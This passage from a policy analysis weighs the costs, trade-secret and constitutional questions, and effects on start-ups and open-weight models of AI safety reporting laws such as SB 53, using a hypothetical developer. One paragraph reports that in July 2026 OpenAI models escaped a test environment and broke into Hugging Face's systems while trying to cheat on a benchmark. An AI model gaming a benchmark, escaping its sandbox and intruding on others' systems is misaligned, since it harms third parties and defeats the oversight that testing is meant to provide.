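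The estimate covers paperwork and does not seem to include the cost of running tests, since BIS wanted the results of any red-teaming a company had conducted. It is also unclear whether "new respondents" included the companies that had answered the January 2024 survey, which were the most likely to file again. Those companies would have had to report only what had changed since, and a company with no changes could have sent a simple note.

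There are some informed opinions on what the state laws cost. Anthropic, for example, thought it could manage even the stricter SB 1047, and Weinberg, who was defending the three laws, thought they cost large developers next to nothing.

The European figures look much more alarming. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate by Laurer and colleagues that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. It also cites a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The paper adds that a developer selling in several countries will have to follow several sets of rules, which would raise the percentage.

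Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of frontier safety reports. Both cover AI systems in general, many of which are far smaller than a frontier model. Laurer and colleagues published theirs in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act and four before experts finished the code of practice. A percentage calculated for a small system also can't be applied to a large one, because much of the work is the same whatever the model cost. A bill of €400,000 is 17 per cent of the cost of a system built for about €2.4 million, but 0.4 per cent of the cost of one built for €100 million.

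### Pricing the hours

Suppose an hour of work costs Larch $200, including overheads, averaged over the engineers and lawyers who do it. At that rate, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for the whole industry would cost $1 million. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. If all 15 filed and did equal work, each would spend 333 hours, about two months of one person's time, which would cost $67,000. If Larch trains one $100 million model a year, filing would add 0.07 per cent to its training costs.

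If fewer companies file, each one's share of the hours goes up. With five companies filing, each would spend $200,000, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of Larch's training run. If Larch alone needed all 5,000 hours, it would spend $1 million, or 1 per cent. The trade associations said BIS had underestimated the hours, and may well have been right, since they were in touch with the people who would do the work. But a single filing would cost Larch 1 per cent of its training run only if BIS's figure were too low by a factor of 15.

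A start-up with a budget of $5 million a year could not pay for a training run above the threshold. BIS counted a firm in this industry as small only if its annual revenue was $47 million or less, which is under half the cost of Larch's run. If the start-up did have to file, the same sums would be a heavier burden, with a $67,000 filing taking 1.3 per cent of its budget and a $1 million filing taking a fifth.

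The table covers a scenario in which the BIS rule had survived and Larch also had to file in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, hire an auditor, and run some tests it would otherwise have skipped. The prices are assumptions, meant to show which items matter most.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost | Share of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One federal filing | 333 hours | $67,000 | 0.07% |
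| Four more filings | 333 hours each, with nothing reused | $267,000 | 0.27% |
| One outside audit | $1 million fee, plus 1,000 hours of staff time | $1.2 million | 1.2% |
| Extra tests | Staff time and computing | $3 million | 3% |
| Total | | $4.5 million | 4.5% |

The four extra filings make up about 6 per cent of the total, even though the example has Larch write each one from scratch. In practice, Larch could reuse most of the text because the three state laws are similar. A single American law would save it about $200,000 a year at most, since it would still have to file in Europe. The EU's model report probably takes much longer to complete than a BIS questionnaire. If it took ten times as long, the total would rise to $5.1 million, and the audit and the tests would still make up four-fifths of it.

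The extra cost depends more on what Larch already does than on the number of governments involved. If Larch would have run the tests anyway, the extra cost falls to $1.5 million. If it has also hired an auditor under the White House accord, and Illinois accepts that auditor's work, it falls to about $330,000, a third of 1 per cent of the cost of the training run. A developer that had never written a framework or hired a red team would pay most of the $4.5 million.

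If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each required a separate audit by a firm they had approved, Larch would spend $4.8 million on audits alone. So far only Illinois requires a yearly audit of compliance. The EU code calls for outside evaluators to examine the model itself, which is a different job, so Larch might already need two contracts. Companies worried about a patchwork of laws therefore have more to fear from incompatible rules on who may audit them than from New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

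The example uses the same price for every hour of work, so it leaves out one difficulty. The people who can best explain a red-teaming result are often still running the tests, and a report due on release day takes them away from that work in the busiest weeks. Larch cannot easily hire more of them, because few people have the skills. More time for the written report would help, and the EU code already allows some. The example also leaves out the revenue Larch would lose if a government review delayed the launch, which could exceed all the costs in the table.

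### Could software do the paperwork?

Marino and Lane think human compliance staff will not be able to keep up with constantly changing AI systems, however much companies spend. They propose automating the work with two programs. An "Inspector" would continually check whether a system complies with the law, and a "Mechanic" would fix any violations, perhaps by making a model unlearn part of its training data. The Inspector would then check the fix.

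Their paper is a research plan that describes the obstacles. The Inspector would need complete and current information about everything the law covers. Some would come from outside suppliers, and researchers have not settled how to verify it without seeing the original data. Passing a system that breaks the law would usually be worse than failing one that obeys it, because nobody would then fix the violation.

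Drafting is the easiest part of safety reporting for frontier developers to automate. A language model can turn Larch's test logs into separate reports in California's and New York's formats, which would reduce the already small cost of duplicate filings. It would reduce the larger costs less, because somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Larch will want a person to approve a document that could bring a $1 million penalty if it misleads the public.

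### What a cheap report is worth

The burden objection concerns benefit as well as cost, so a $67,000 report is still a waste if nobody learns anything from it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found this problem in laws that make developers describe their training data. The required information is often not enough to meet the laws' stated goals, officials have trouble checking whether it is true, and even accurate information may not change how developers behave. The paper cites Guha and colleagues' argument that disclosure rules may be cheap to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on.

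The hardest part is checking whether a developer's description of its training data is complete. Someone who has only the finished model usually cannot tell, because a model can memorise a document and never reproduce it. A proper check requires access to the data, and giving an outsider that access costs the developer more and exposes more of its secrets.

Much the same is true of safety reports. Larch can easily write that it tested its model for bioweapons risks and found them low, but readers can't check that claim. If Larch gives an evaluator the full test results and the model, the evaluator can check it, but Larch must pay the evaluator and trust them with its secrets. Critics who call reporting a burden and critics who call it empty are both describing real problems, and a government that addresses one group's complaint will usually annoy the other.

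### Trade secrets

The fullest test of the secrecy objection so far concerns training data. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a summary of the data used to train their AI systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that forcing it to reveal them amounts to taking its property, which the Constitution restricts.

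Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. On appeal, California's lawyers said xAI had still not named a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

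The summaries companies have posted reveal little. xAI lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. A competitor could have guessed most of this. But the law's 12 topics are open-ended, so xAI has some reason to worry about how much detail California might demand later.

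Some safety disclosures would help a developer's rivals more than others. A rival would learn a great deal from Larch's plans for its next training run, which BIS wanted six months in advance, or from an account of what an unreleased model can do, but it would learn little about building a better model from how Larch tested for bioweapons risks.

The rules protect trade secrets in two main ways. SB 53 lets developers redact them from what they publish. This keeps them from rivals, but readers outside the company cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an embarrassing result. Confidential filing avoids that problem because officials see the whole document. California uses it for models that companies use internally, and the EU uses it for most of the model report. Information filed under BIS's rule would have had unusually strong protection, because section 705 prohibits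 publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

### Helping attackers and spies

A report can help people misuse a model if it includes the exact rewordings that got past the safeguards. Larch can usually avoid this by reporting how often an attack worked and leaving out its wording. An official who needs the wording can ask for it privately.

Spying is harder to prevent than publication, because a legal ban does not stop spies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". Its files would have held the plans, test results and security measures of up to 15 companies, which a spy would otherwise have had to steal from each company separately.

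Companies already keep all this on their own systems, along with the weights, which are worth far more to a thief than a report about them. The added risk depends on how many agencies hold a copy and how well they protect it compared with how well the companies do. Duplicate filing may therefore matter more for security than for staff time. Four extra filings cost Larch at most $267,000 in the example, but they give spies four more offices to attack, and the shared material is only as safe as the least secure of the five.

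Governments could reduce the risk without giving up the reports. One agency could hold the full file and send the others a summary, or officials could read the most sensitive pages at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. Officials could also ask whether an outsider had tested Larch's security and what standard it met, without collecting a full description of its security measures. Each option makes it harder for officials to compare companies or notice changes over several years.

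### Can the government make a company publish its risks?

An order to publish information regulates speech, so American companies can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the result depends heavily on which of three tests a judge applies.

Strict scrutiny requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest without requiring more than necessary. Under the most lenient test, named after the case *Zauderer*, the state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and does not unduly burden the company.

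Courts used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. That began to change in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that a notice about abortion was too controversial to qualify for it. Companies have since persuaded judges that scientific disagreement can also make a warning controversial. Courts used that reasoning to strike down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. An AI company could try the same argument, since experts disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

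| Ruling | What the law made companies disclose | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2018 | Notices about services at crisis pregnancy centres | Court struck the law down | Sokhansanj and Arnold |
| Ninth Circuit, 2019 | A warning about radiation from phones in pockets | Court upheld the law | Sokhansanj and Arnold |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Social media companies' reports on how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Court blocked the reports | Sokhansanj and Arnold |
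| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Online services' reports on risks to children | Court blocked the reports | Sokhansanj and Arnold |
| District court, March 2026 | Summaries of AI training data | Law stays in force during the case | Popular AI |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | A company's own greenhouse gas emissions | Law stays in force during the case | Morrison Foerster |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Emissions by suppliers and customers; reports on climate-related financial risk | Court blocked both for now | Morrison Foerster |

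In the xAI case, Bernal thought the data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and considered it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, but he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

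Nine days before that hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate laws, giving the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups a partial victory (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). That ruling is the best available guide to how the court might treat SB 53.

The court let California keep requiring large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, treating these reports as commercial speech that gives investors accurate facts. It applied strict scrutiny to the required reports on supplier and customer emissions and on financial risk. Companies can only estimate much of what their suppliers and customers emit, so the court doubted that those reports would be accurate enough to justify requiring them. The financial risk reports failed for a reason more relevant to AI. They required companies to predict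 future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to express value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still argue the full case.

By that reasoning, some parts of SB 53 would be more likely to hold up in court than others. If Larch tested its model on 500 virology questions and it answered 410 correctly, that result is a fact about Larch's own product, much like a company's data on its own emissions. The 2024 ruling on social media suggested that a state may also require a company to publish policies it already has, which supports the rule on safety frameworks. An assessment of whether the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths looks more like the climate-risk reports,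 because it is a prediction about uncertain events.

California would have good replies to a constitutional challenge. SB 53 lets developers set their own danger thresholds, so it imposes less of the state's own framework than the climate law did, and the reports concern the developer's own models. The risk of AI helping people make nerve agents is also a less partisan subject than climate change, although the White House called the RAISE Act "woke". Sending risk assessments to officials in confidence would ease the worry about trade secrets, but it might not settle the constitutional question, since the law would still make Larch put its judgement into words.

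Developers' voluntary safety work makes SB 53 cheap to comply with, but it could also count against the law in court. One reason the climate-risk law failed was that California could have encouraged companies to report voluntarily. A lawyer for Larch could point out that the leading developers already publish frameworks and test results without a law. The state could answer, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024, that voluntary reports need not be truthful.

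A sweeping win for xAI could affect not just training data rules but also SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Congress could not avoid the problem by preempting those laws, because the First Amendment also limits federal disclosure rules. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Even a narrower ruling that confirmed intermediate scrutiny would make it easier for companies to sue and to delay new laws while judges consider them.

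If reporting requirements were removed, companies might not like what replaced them. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring companies to report on them. For AI, direct regulation would mean rules on which models a company may train or release. Most of the industry has fought such rules much harder than reporting requirements.

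## Do reporting rules hold back start-ups and open-weight models?

A filing that costs Larch less than a thousandth of its training budget could be a serious expense for a company with six employees. The innovation objection is mostly about the smaller company, and it has four steps:

1. Complying with a safety law has fixed costs, such as lawyers' time, that depend little on a developer's size.
2. These costs take a larger share of a small developer's money.
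3. A law may begin by covering only the largest developers, but its threshold will soon catch small ones as computing gets cheaper.
4. Fewer companies will therefore start building models, and the existing ones will face less competition.

Andreessen Horowitz made much of this argument in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The firm wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups must hire expensive outside ones, and that even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on computing. The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute, but the third is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mixed.

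### How fast the thresholds catch up

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that fewer than ten models had used more than 10^23 operations in training in 2021, and more than 40 had by 2023. Training compute was growing 4.1-fold each year, so the firm expected the number of models under SB 1047 to at least triple within a year. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "supercomputer" so low that a modern smartphone would exceed it.

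At that growth rate, a developer whose largest model used 10^24 operations would pass 10^26 in a little over three years. But it would have to increase its computing as fast as the leading companies, and few start-ups can raise enough money to do that.

A reporting threshold fixed at 10^26 operations could apply to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Training a model with that many operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, according to Understanding AI. If the price halves every two years, the same run will cost $50 million in mid-2026 and $12.5 million in mid-2030.

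As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch had projected from past trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a lower Epoch forecast of about ten by 2026. The count may be low because growth was slower than the trend, or because outsiders could not estimate how much computing the newer models used.

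These forecasts also count models rather than companies, which makes the law's reach look wider than it is. If ten companies each released five models a year, they would produce 200 in four years. Still, a young company can reach the threshold, as xAI did with Grok 3 when it was less than two years old. But xAI had raised billions of dollars and could afford legal advice.

Wiener had added the $100 million cost threshold to SB 1047 to deal with falling prices. Andreessen Horowitz thought start-ups would soon exceed the threshold anyway. Understanding AI warned instead that developers would learn to build ever more powerful models for less than $100 million, making the bill "toothless". The two predictions could not both be true of the same companies, and the second seems better founded because a fixed dollar amount buys more computing every year.

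### What a small developer would owe

SB 53 protects small developers through a revenue threshold rather than a training-cost threshold. An earlier version of the bill applied the fuller duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, but legislators raised this to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed smaller models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope.

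Suppose a start-up called Alder has $40 million in annual revenue. In 2026 it spends $60 million of its investors' money to train a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. The table shows what several laws and proposals would require of it.

| Rule | What Alder would owe | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 | The same quarterly reports as the largest developers | The rule used compute alone |
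| SB 1047 | Nothing | Training cost less than $100 million |
| SB 53 | A basic release report and incident reports | Revenue is below $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A basic release report and incident reports | Revenue is below $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The model is above 10^25 operations |
| Anthropic's June 2026 plan | Nothing | Alder earns and spends too little |
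| Hassabis's July 2026 plan | Eventually, a test it must pass | Only if the model scores high enough on benchmarks |

The innovation argument is weak against the state laws, which would require little of Alder. Alder could not avoid these duties by moving out of California, because SB 53 also covers developers elsewhere that make their models available in the state, as Kilpatrick Townsend notes. This weakens Andreessen Horowitz's prediction that such laws would drive developers out of the state, since a developer that left would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

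The argument is stronger against the EU AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties regardless of a company's revenue. At the same assumed prices, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $5 million in 2026, which many start-ups could afford. Alder would still have to meet the duties on systemic-risk models if it published its weights. The European company Mistral signed the code of practice, which suggests that a company much smaller than Google can manage these duties, but it also joined other companies in asking for a two-year pause.

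California may have made its threshold harder to correct. The state reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but according to the committee's analysis, legislators struck the attorney general's power to adjust them by regulation. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to a similar power in SB 1047 because officials might use it to regulate more start-ups, though officials could also have used it to raise an outdated threshold. If a 10^26-operation training run costs $12.5 million in 2030 and legislators haven't raised the threshold, small developers will be filing reports on models that are no longer near the frontier.

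### Lessons from European privacy law

There is little direct evidence for or against the last step of the argument, that fewer companies will enter the market. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it covers too few developers for anyone to measure a change in the number of new ones. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

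*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The economists modelled the market with and without the law and estimated that it cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

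*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the market rose by 17 per cent, partly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

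Both studies support the general claim that regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety laws, because the GDPR applied to almost any business that handled Europeans' personal data. A student with a free app had to comply or leave the market, but could release a hundred AI models without coming near SB 53's threshold. If legislators put a reporting duty on every developer of a language model, the app study would be a serious reason for concern. It already has some relevance to the EU's documentation duties, which apply to general-purpose models of every size.

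The website study may transfer better to AI. Websites dropped small suppliers although no law required it, perhaps because a big name seemed safer. A hospital choosing an AI model might prefer Larch, which publishes a long safety framework and has an auditor, to Alder, which publishes a short report. An exemption would then save Alder money but could lose it customers. Reporting could also help small developers, because buyers who know nothing about any developer's testing may choose the most famous one. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can advance competition, and published test results would at least give Alder a way to show that its model was as good as Larch's.

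### Why open-weight models are different

Laws that do not apply to start-ups can also affect them, because many cannot afford to train a large model and build on one that somebody else has published. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* warned that compliance costs might persuade large companies to stop publishing their models. Thirty economists and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, argued in Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* that open-source AI makes it easier for new companies to enter the market and challenge the leaders. They did not estimate how much easier, and they acknowledged "vigorous debate" about whether it also helps malicious users.

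Exempting small developers does not address this problem, because the developer that has to comply is a large one. The problem remains unless that developer can comply and still publish its weights.

If Larch hosts a model, the model runs on Larch's computers and customers send it prompts over the internet, so Larch can look for suspicious requests, close an account, add a filter overnight or switch the model off. If Larch publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own machines. Larch cannot see their prompts or delete their copies.

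Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, according to Understanding AI. The cost of fine-tuning has been falling, and in a 2024 request for comments, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, linked that trend to the risk of misuse. Other users fine-tune models for harmless reasons, such as making them better at Portuguese. Within months of Meta's release of Llama 3, people had downloaded it more than a million times and uploaded over 600 modified versions to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to AI Alliance.

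| Duty | If Larch hosts the model | If Larch publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and test results by release | Larch can do this | Larch can do this equally well |
| Shut the model down | Switch off the servers | Switch off only its own copies |
| Fix a dangerous flaw | Change the model for everyone at once | Publish a new version and hope people switch |
| Check who is using it | Look at customer accounts | Count downloads, at best |
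| Report incidents | Search its own records | Rely on other people to tell it |
| Withdraw the model from a country | Block customers there | Remove the download, but leave existing copies |

A reporting mandate that ends at release, as most of SB 53 does, works for both open-weight and closed models. Duties that assume the developer still controls the model after release are a problem for open-weight developers. California's incident reports are a mild example, since Larch cannot report misuse it never hears about. An open-weight developer could not obey a duty to shut down every copy of its model.

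### Objections from open-source advocates

The open-source case against regulation was fairly general at first. Around the time of Biden's 2023 order, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. The statement did not discuss any particular rule, so a signatory could still support the order's reporting duty.

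Andreessen Horowitz was blunter about the order and sent Biden a letter that the heads of Mistral and the coding start-up Replit also signed. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, complained that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "do not speak for the vast majority" of people who had contributed to the industry, the Press Herald reported. But the order's reporting requirement did not stop anyone from publishing a model's weights.

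Open-source advocates had more specific objections to SB 1047. The early version that the AI Alliance opposed required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. The group asked how anyone could do this after strangers had downloaded the weights, which the bill did not address. The bill exempted less dangerous models, but a developer had to decide before training whether its model qualified. A model did not qualify if outside experts could give it a dangerous ability through fine-tuning. The AI Alliance objected that fine-tuning can add almost any ability to a model, so hardly any model would qualify.

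It asked legislators to make the exemption workable, limit duties to situations the developer controls, and add exceptions for open-source models. Wiener accepted much of the request to limit duties, and the final shutdown duty covered only models and copies in the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz still read the August text as covering every copy of an unmodified model, and added that hackers might also use a built-in kill switch.

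The rules on modified copies were harder to settle. Meta told Wiener that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner. The version Understanding AI examined in July would have required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" about modified copies as well as the original. Suppose Larch publishes its weights and a stranger spends $5,000 removing the safeguards. Larch cannot prevent this, so cautious lawyers might advise it never to publish its weights. The final bill required reasonable care instead, which is easier to show, but a court would still have had to decide whether publishing the weights met that standard.

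Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI sent Wiener a joint letter on 8 August 2024 (Mozilla, 2024). They compared Larch's position to that of a word processor company, which cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note with its product. They wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and users according to what each could do. They also liked parts of the bill, especially the public computing cluster. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source.

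Anthropic had answered a similar comparison that summer by pointing out that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. That is a good answer for a hosted model but a much weaker one for an open-weight model, since the user can train the refusals away. The word-processor comparison also has a weakness, because a word processor does not teach its user how to make a virus. If a model can do that, Larch's decision to publish matters more because Larch has no control over the model after release.

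SB 53 avoids most of this argument by holding developers to their own frameworks and leaving out the shutdown duty. It may still leave a problem for people who modify models. The compute total includes fine-tuning, so if the original developer's computing counts towards a modified version, a start-up that spends $5,000 adapting a very large open-weight model could be classed as a frontier developer. Its revenue would be too low for the fuller duties to apply, but it would help if California made clear that small changes create no duties at all.

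### The July 2026 letter

The argument over open weights intensified again in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter on 24 July in response to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

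The original letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. The companies that signed it argued that banning open weights was the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They added that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because those can fail or fall into the wrong hands.

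That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The incident supports the companies' claims that closed models can cause harm and that defenders benefit from open ones. It is also a reason to be careful about releasing weights, since nobody could switch off every copy of a model with the same abilities once its weights were public.

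The signatories praised rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, and did not oppose reporting or testing. But they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach suits hosted models better than open ones, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model the same day it causes harm. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so evidence of harm comes too late for the developer to act on it.

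### Testing before an irreversible release

Dario Amodei made a related argument in a reply for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never supported a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little against terrorists, because the ban would restrict legitimate businesses and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

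The case for this holds even if open-weight models are no more dangerous on average. Suppose Larch misses a flaw that lets users get help with a pathogen, and discovers it ten weeks after release. If Larch hosts the model, it can limit users' access to the flaw to those ten weeks, but if it published the weights, users can keep the flawed version permanently. A test that would have found the flaw is therefore worth more to the public when the weights are published, although it costs about the same. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Understanding AI, went further and thought that if SB 1047 stopped some releases, those releases deserved to be stopped.

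Amodei disagreed with the open letter about whether wide access to models helps attackers or defenders more. He argued that someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using ordinary materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. The signatories were thinking mainly about cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Both sides could be right about their own example, which is a reason to test for biological and cyber risks separately.

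Testing an open-weight model properly means testing what people could turn it into. The AI Alliance's objection applies here, because no evaluator can try every possible modification. But evaluators can spend a fixed sum, perhaps $100,000, on fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals and then test what it can do. This reveals abilities the model already had, without making Larch responsible for someone who spends millions teaching the model new biology and who could have started from another model anyway.

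Larch could also host the model for a few months before publishing the weights, and use what it learns from customers. The delay would hurt start-ups somewhat, especially those that want to run the model on their own machines, but less than a rule that led Larch to keep the weights private for good. Amodei also mentioned new training methods that might make open-weight models safer, so if a model fails a test one year, its developer might be able to publish a successor the next.

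### Do the largest developers want to shut out rivals?

Some critics think large developers support regulation because it hurts their competitors. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

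In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes that governments should mostly rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, because they are harder for one industry to shape. He cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the benefit of the regulated industry. He also uses Mancur Olson's explanation of how this happens. A rule that favours Google may be worth billions to the company and cost each citizen only a few dollars, so Google lobbies for it and citizens don't lobby against it.

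If large developers wanted the rules to hold back rivals, one would expect them to have supported SB 1047, the most demanding state bill, and opposed exemptions for small companies. One would also expect those that sell closed models to have favoured restrictions on open ones.

Most of the record does not support the charge that large AI companies back regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for a weaker version. Anthropic's 2026 plan exempted smaller developers. The best evidence for the charge is OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023, because a licensing requirement can keep newcomers out altogether, but by 2026 the company wanted tests that could not block a release.

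Open weights are a harder case for Anthropic. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found Anthropic's missing signature more interesting than all the others, and another critic wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei denied protecting Anthropic's business. He had opposed a ban on open-weight models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. But he also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which would protect his company from cheaper imitators whatever his reasons.

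Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell closed models. This is weak evidence against a simple explanation based on self-interest, because the companies gave up little by signing. They could oppose a ban on open weights and still support compulsory tests, as their leaders had done that summer.

The opponents of regulation have interests as well. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Andreessen Horowitz managed investments in nearly 100 AI development companies when it wrote to Wiener. IBM and Meta, both large companies, launched the AI Alliance. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. The AI Alliance was right that nobody can shut down a model on a stranger's computer.

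Regulatory capture may be happening less dramatically than Horowitz suggested. Large companies have been better at weakening rules than at using them against rivals, as in the talks over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code. Small developers often benefited from the weaker rules too.

The danger to small developers would grow if testing became compulsory and the largest companies paid for the testers. Under Hassabis's plan, Alder might have to pass tests written by a body that got much of its budget from Alder's larger rivals. The independent majority on the body's board might keep the tests fair, but that could depend on who appointed them.

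## Does pre-release review help foreign competitors?

American AI developers of every size compete with Chinese rivals. Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both warnings and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy they support, in which a country gives up safety rules to stay ahead.

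The competitiveness argument depends on four claims: review delays releases, the delay shrinks a country's lead, rivals face no similar delay, and the lost lead matters more than the safety gained.

The argument that pre-release review helps foreign competitors mostly doesn't apply to reporting rules such as SB 53, because they don't delay releases. It is much more relevant to rules that let a government test a model before release.

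### How many days does a review cost?

A review usually costs a developer fewer days than it lasts, because the developer would have spent some of that time testing the model anyway. A simple estimate is:

net delay = review period − the part that overlaps with the developer's own testing

Suppose Larch is 90 days ahead of its closest Chinese rival. The table shows how much of that lead it keeps.

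| Rule | Overlap with Larch's own tests | Net delay | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the day of release | Not applicable | None | 90 days |
| 30-day review | Half | 15 days | 75 days |
| 30-day review | None | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90-day review | Half | 45 days | 45 days |
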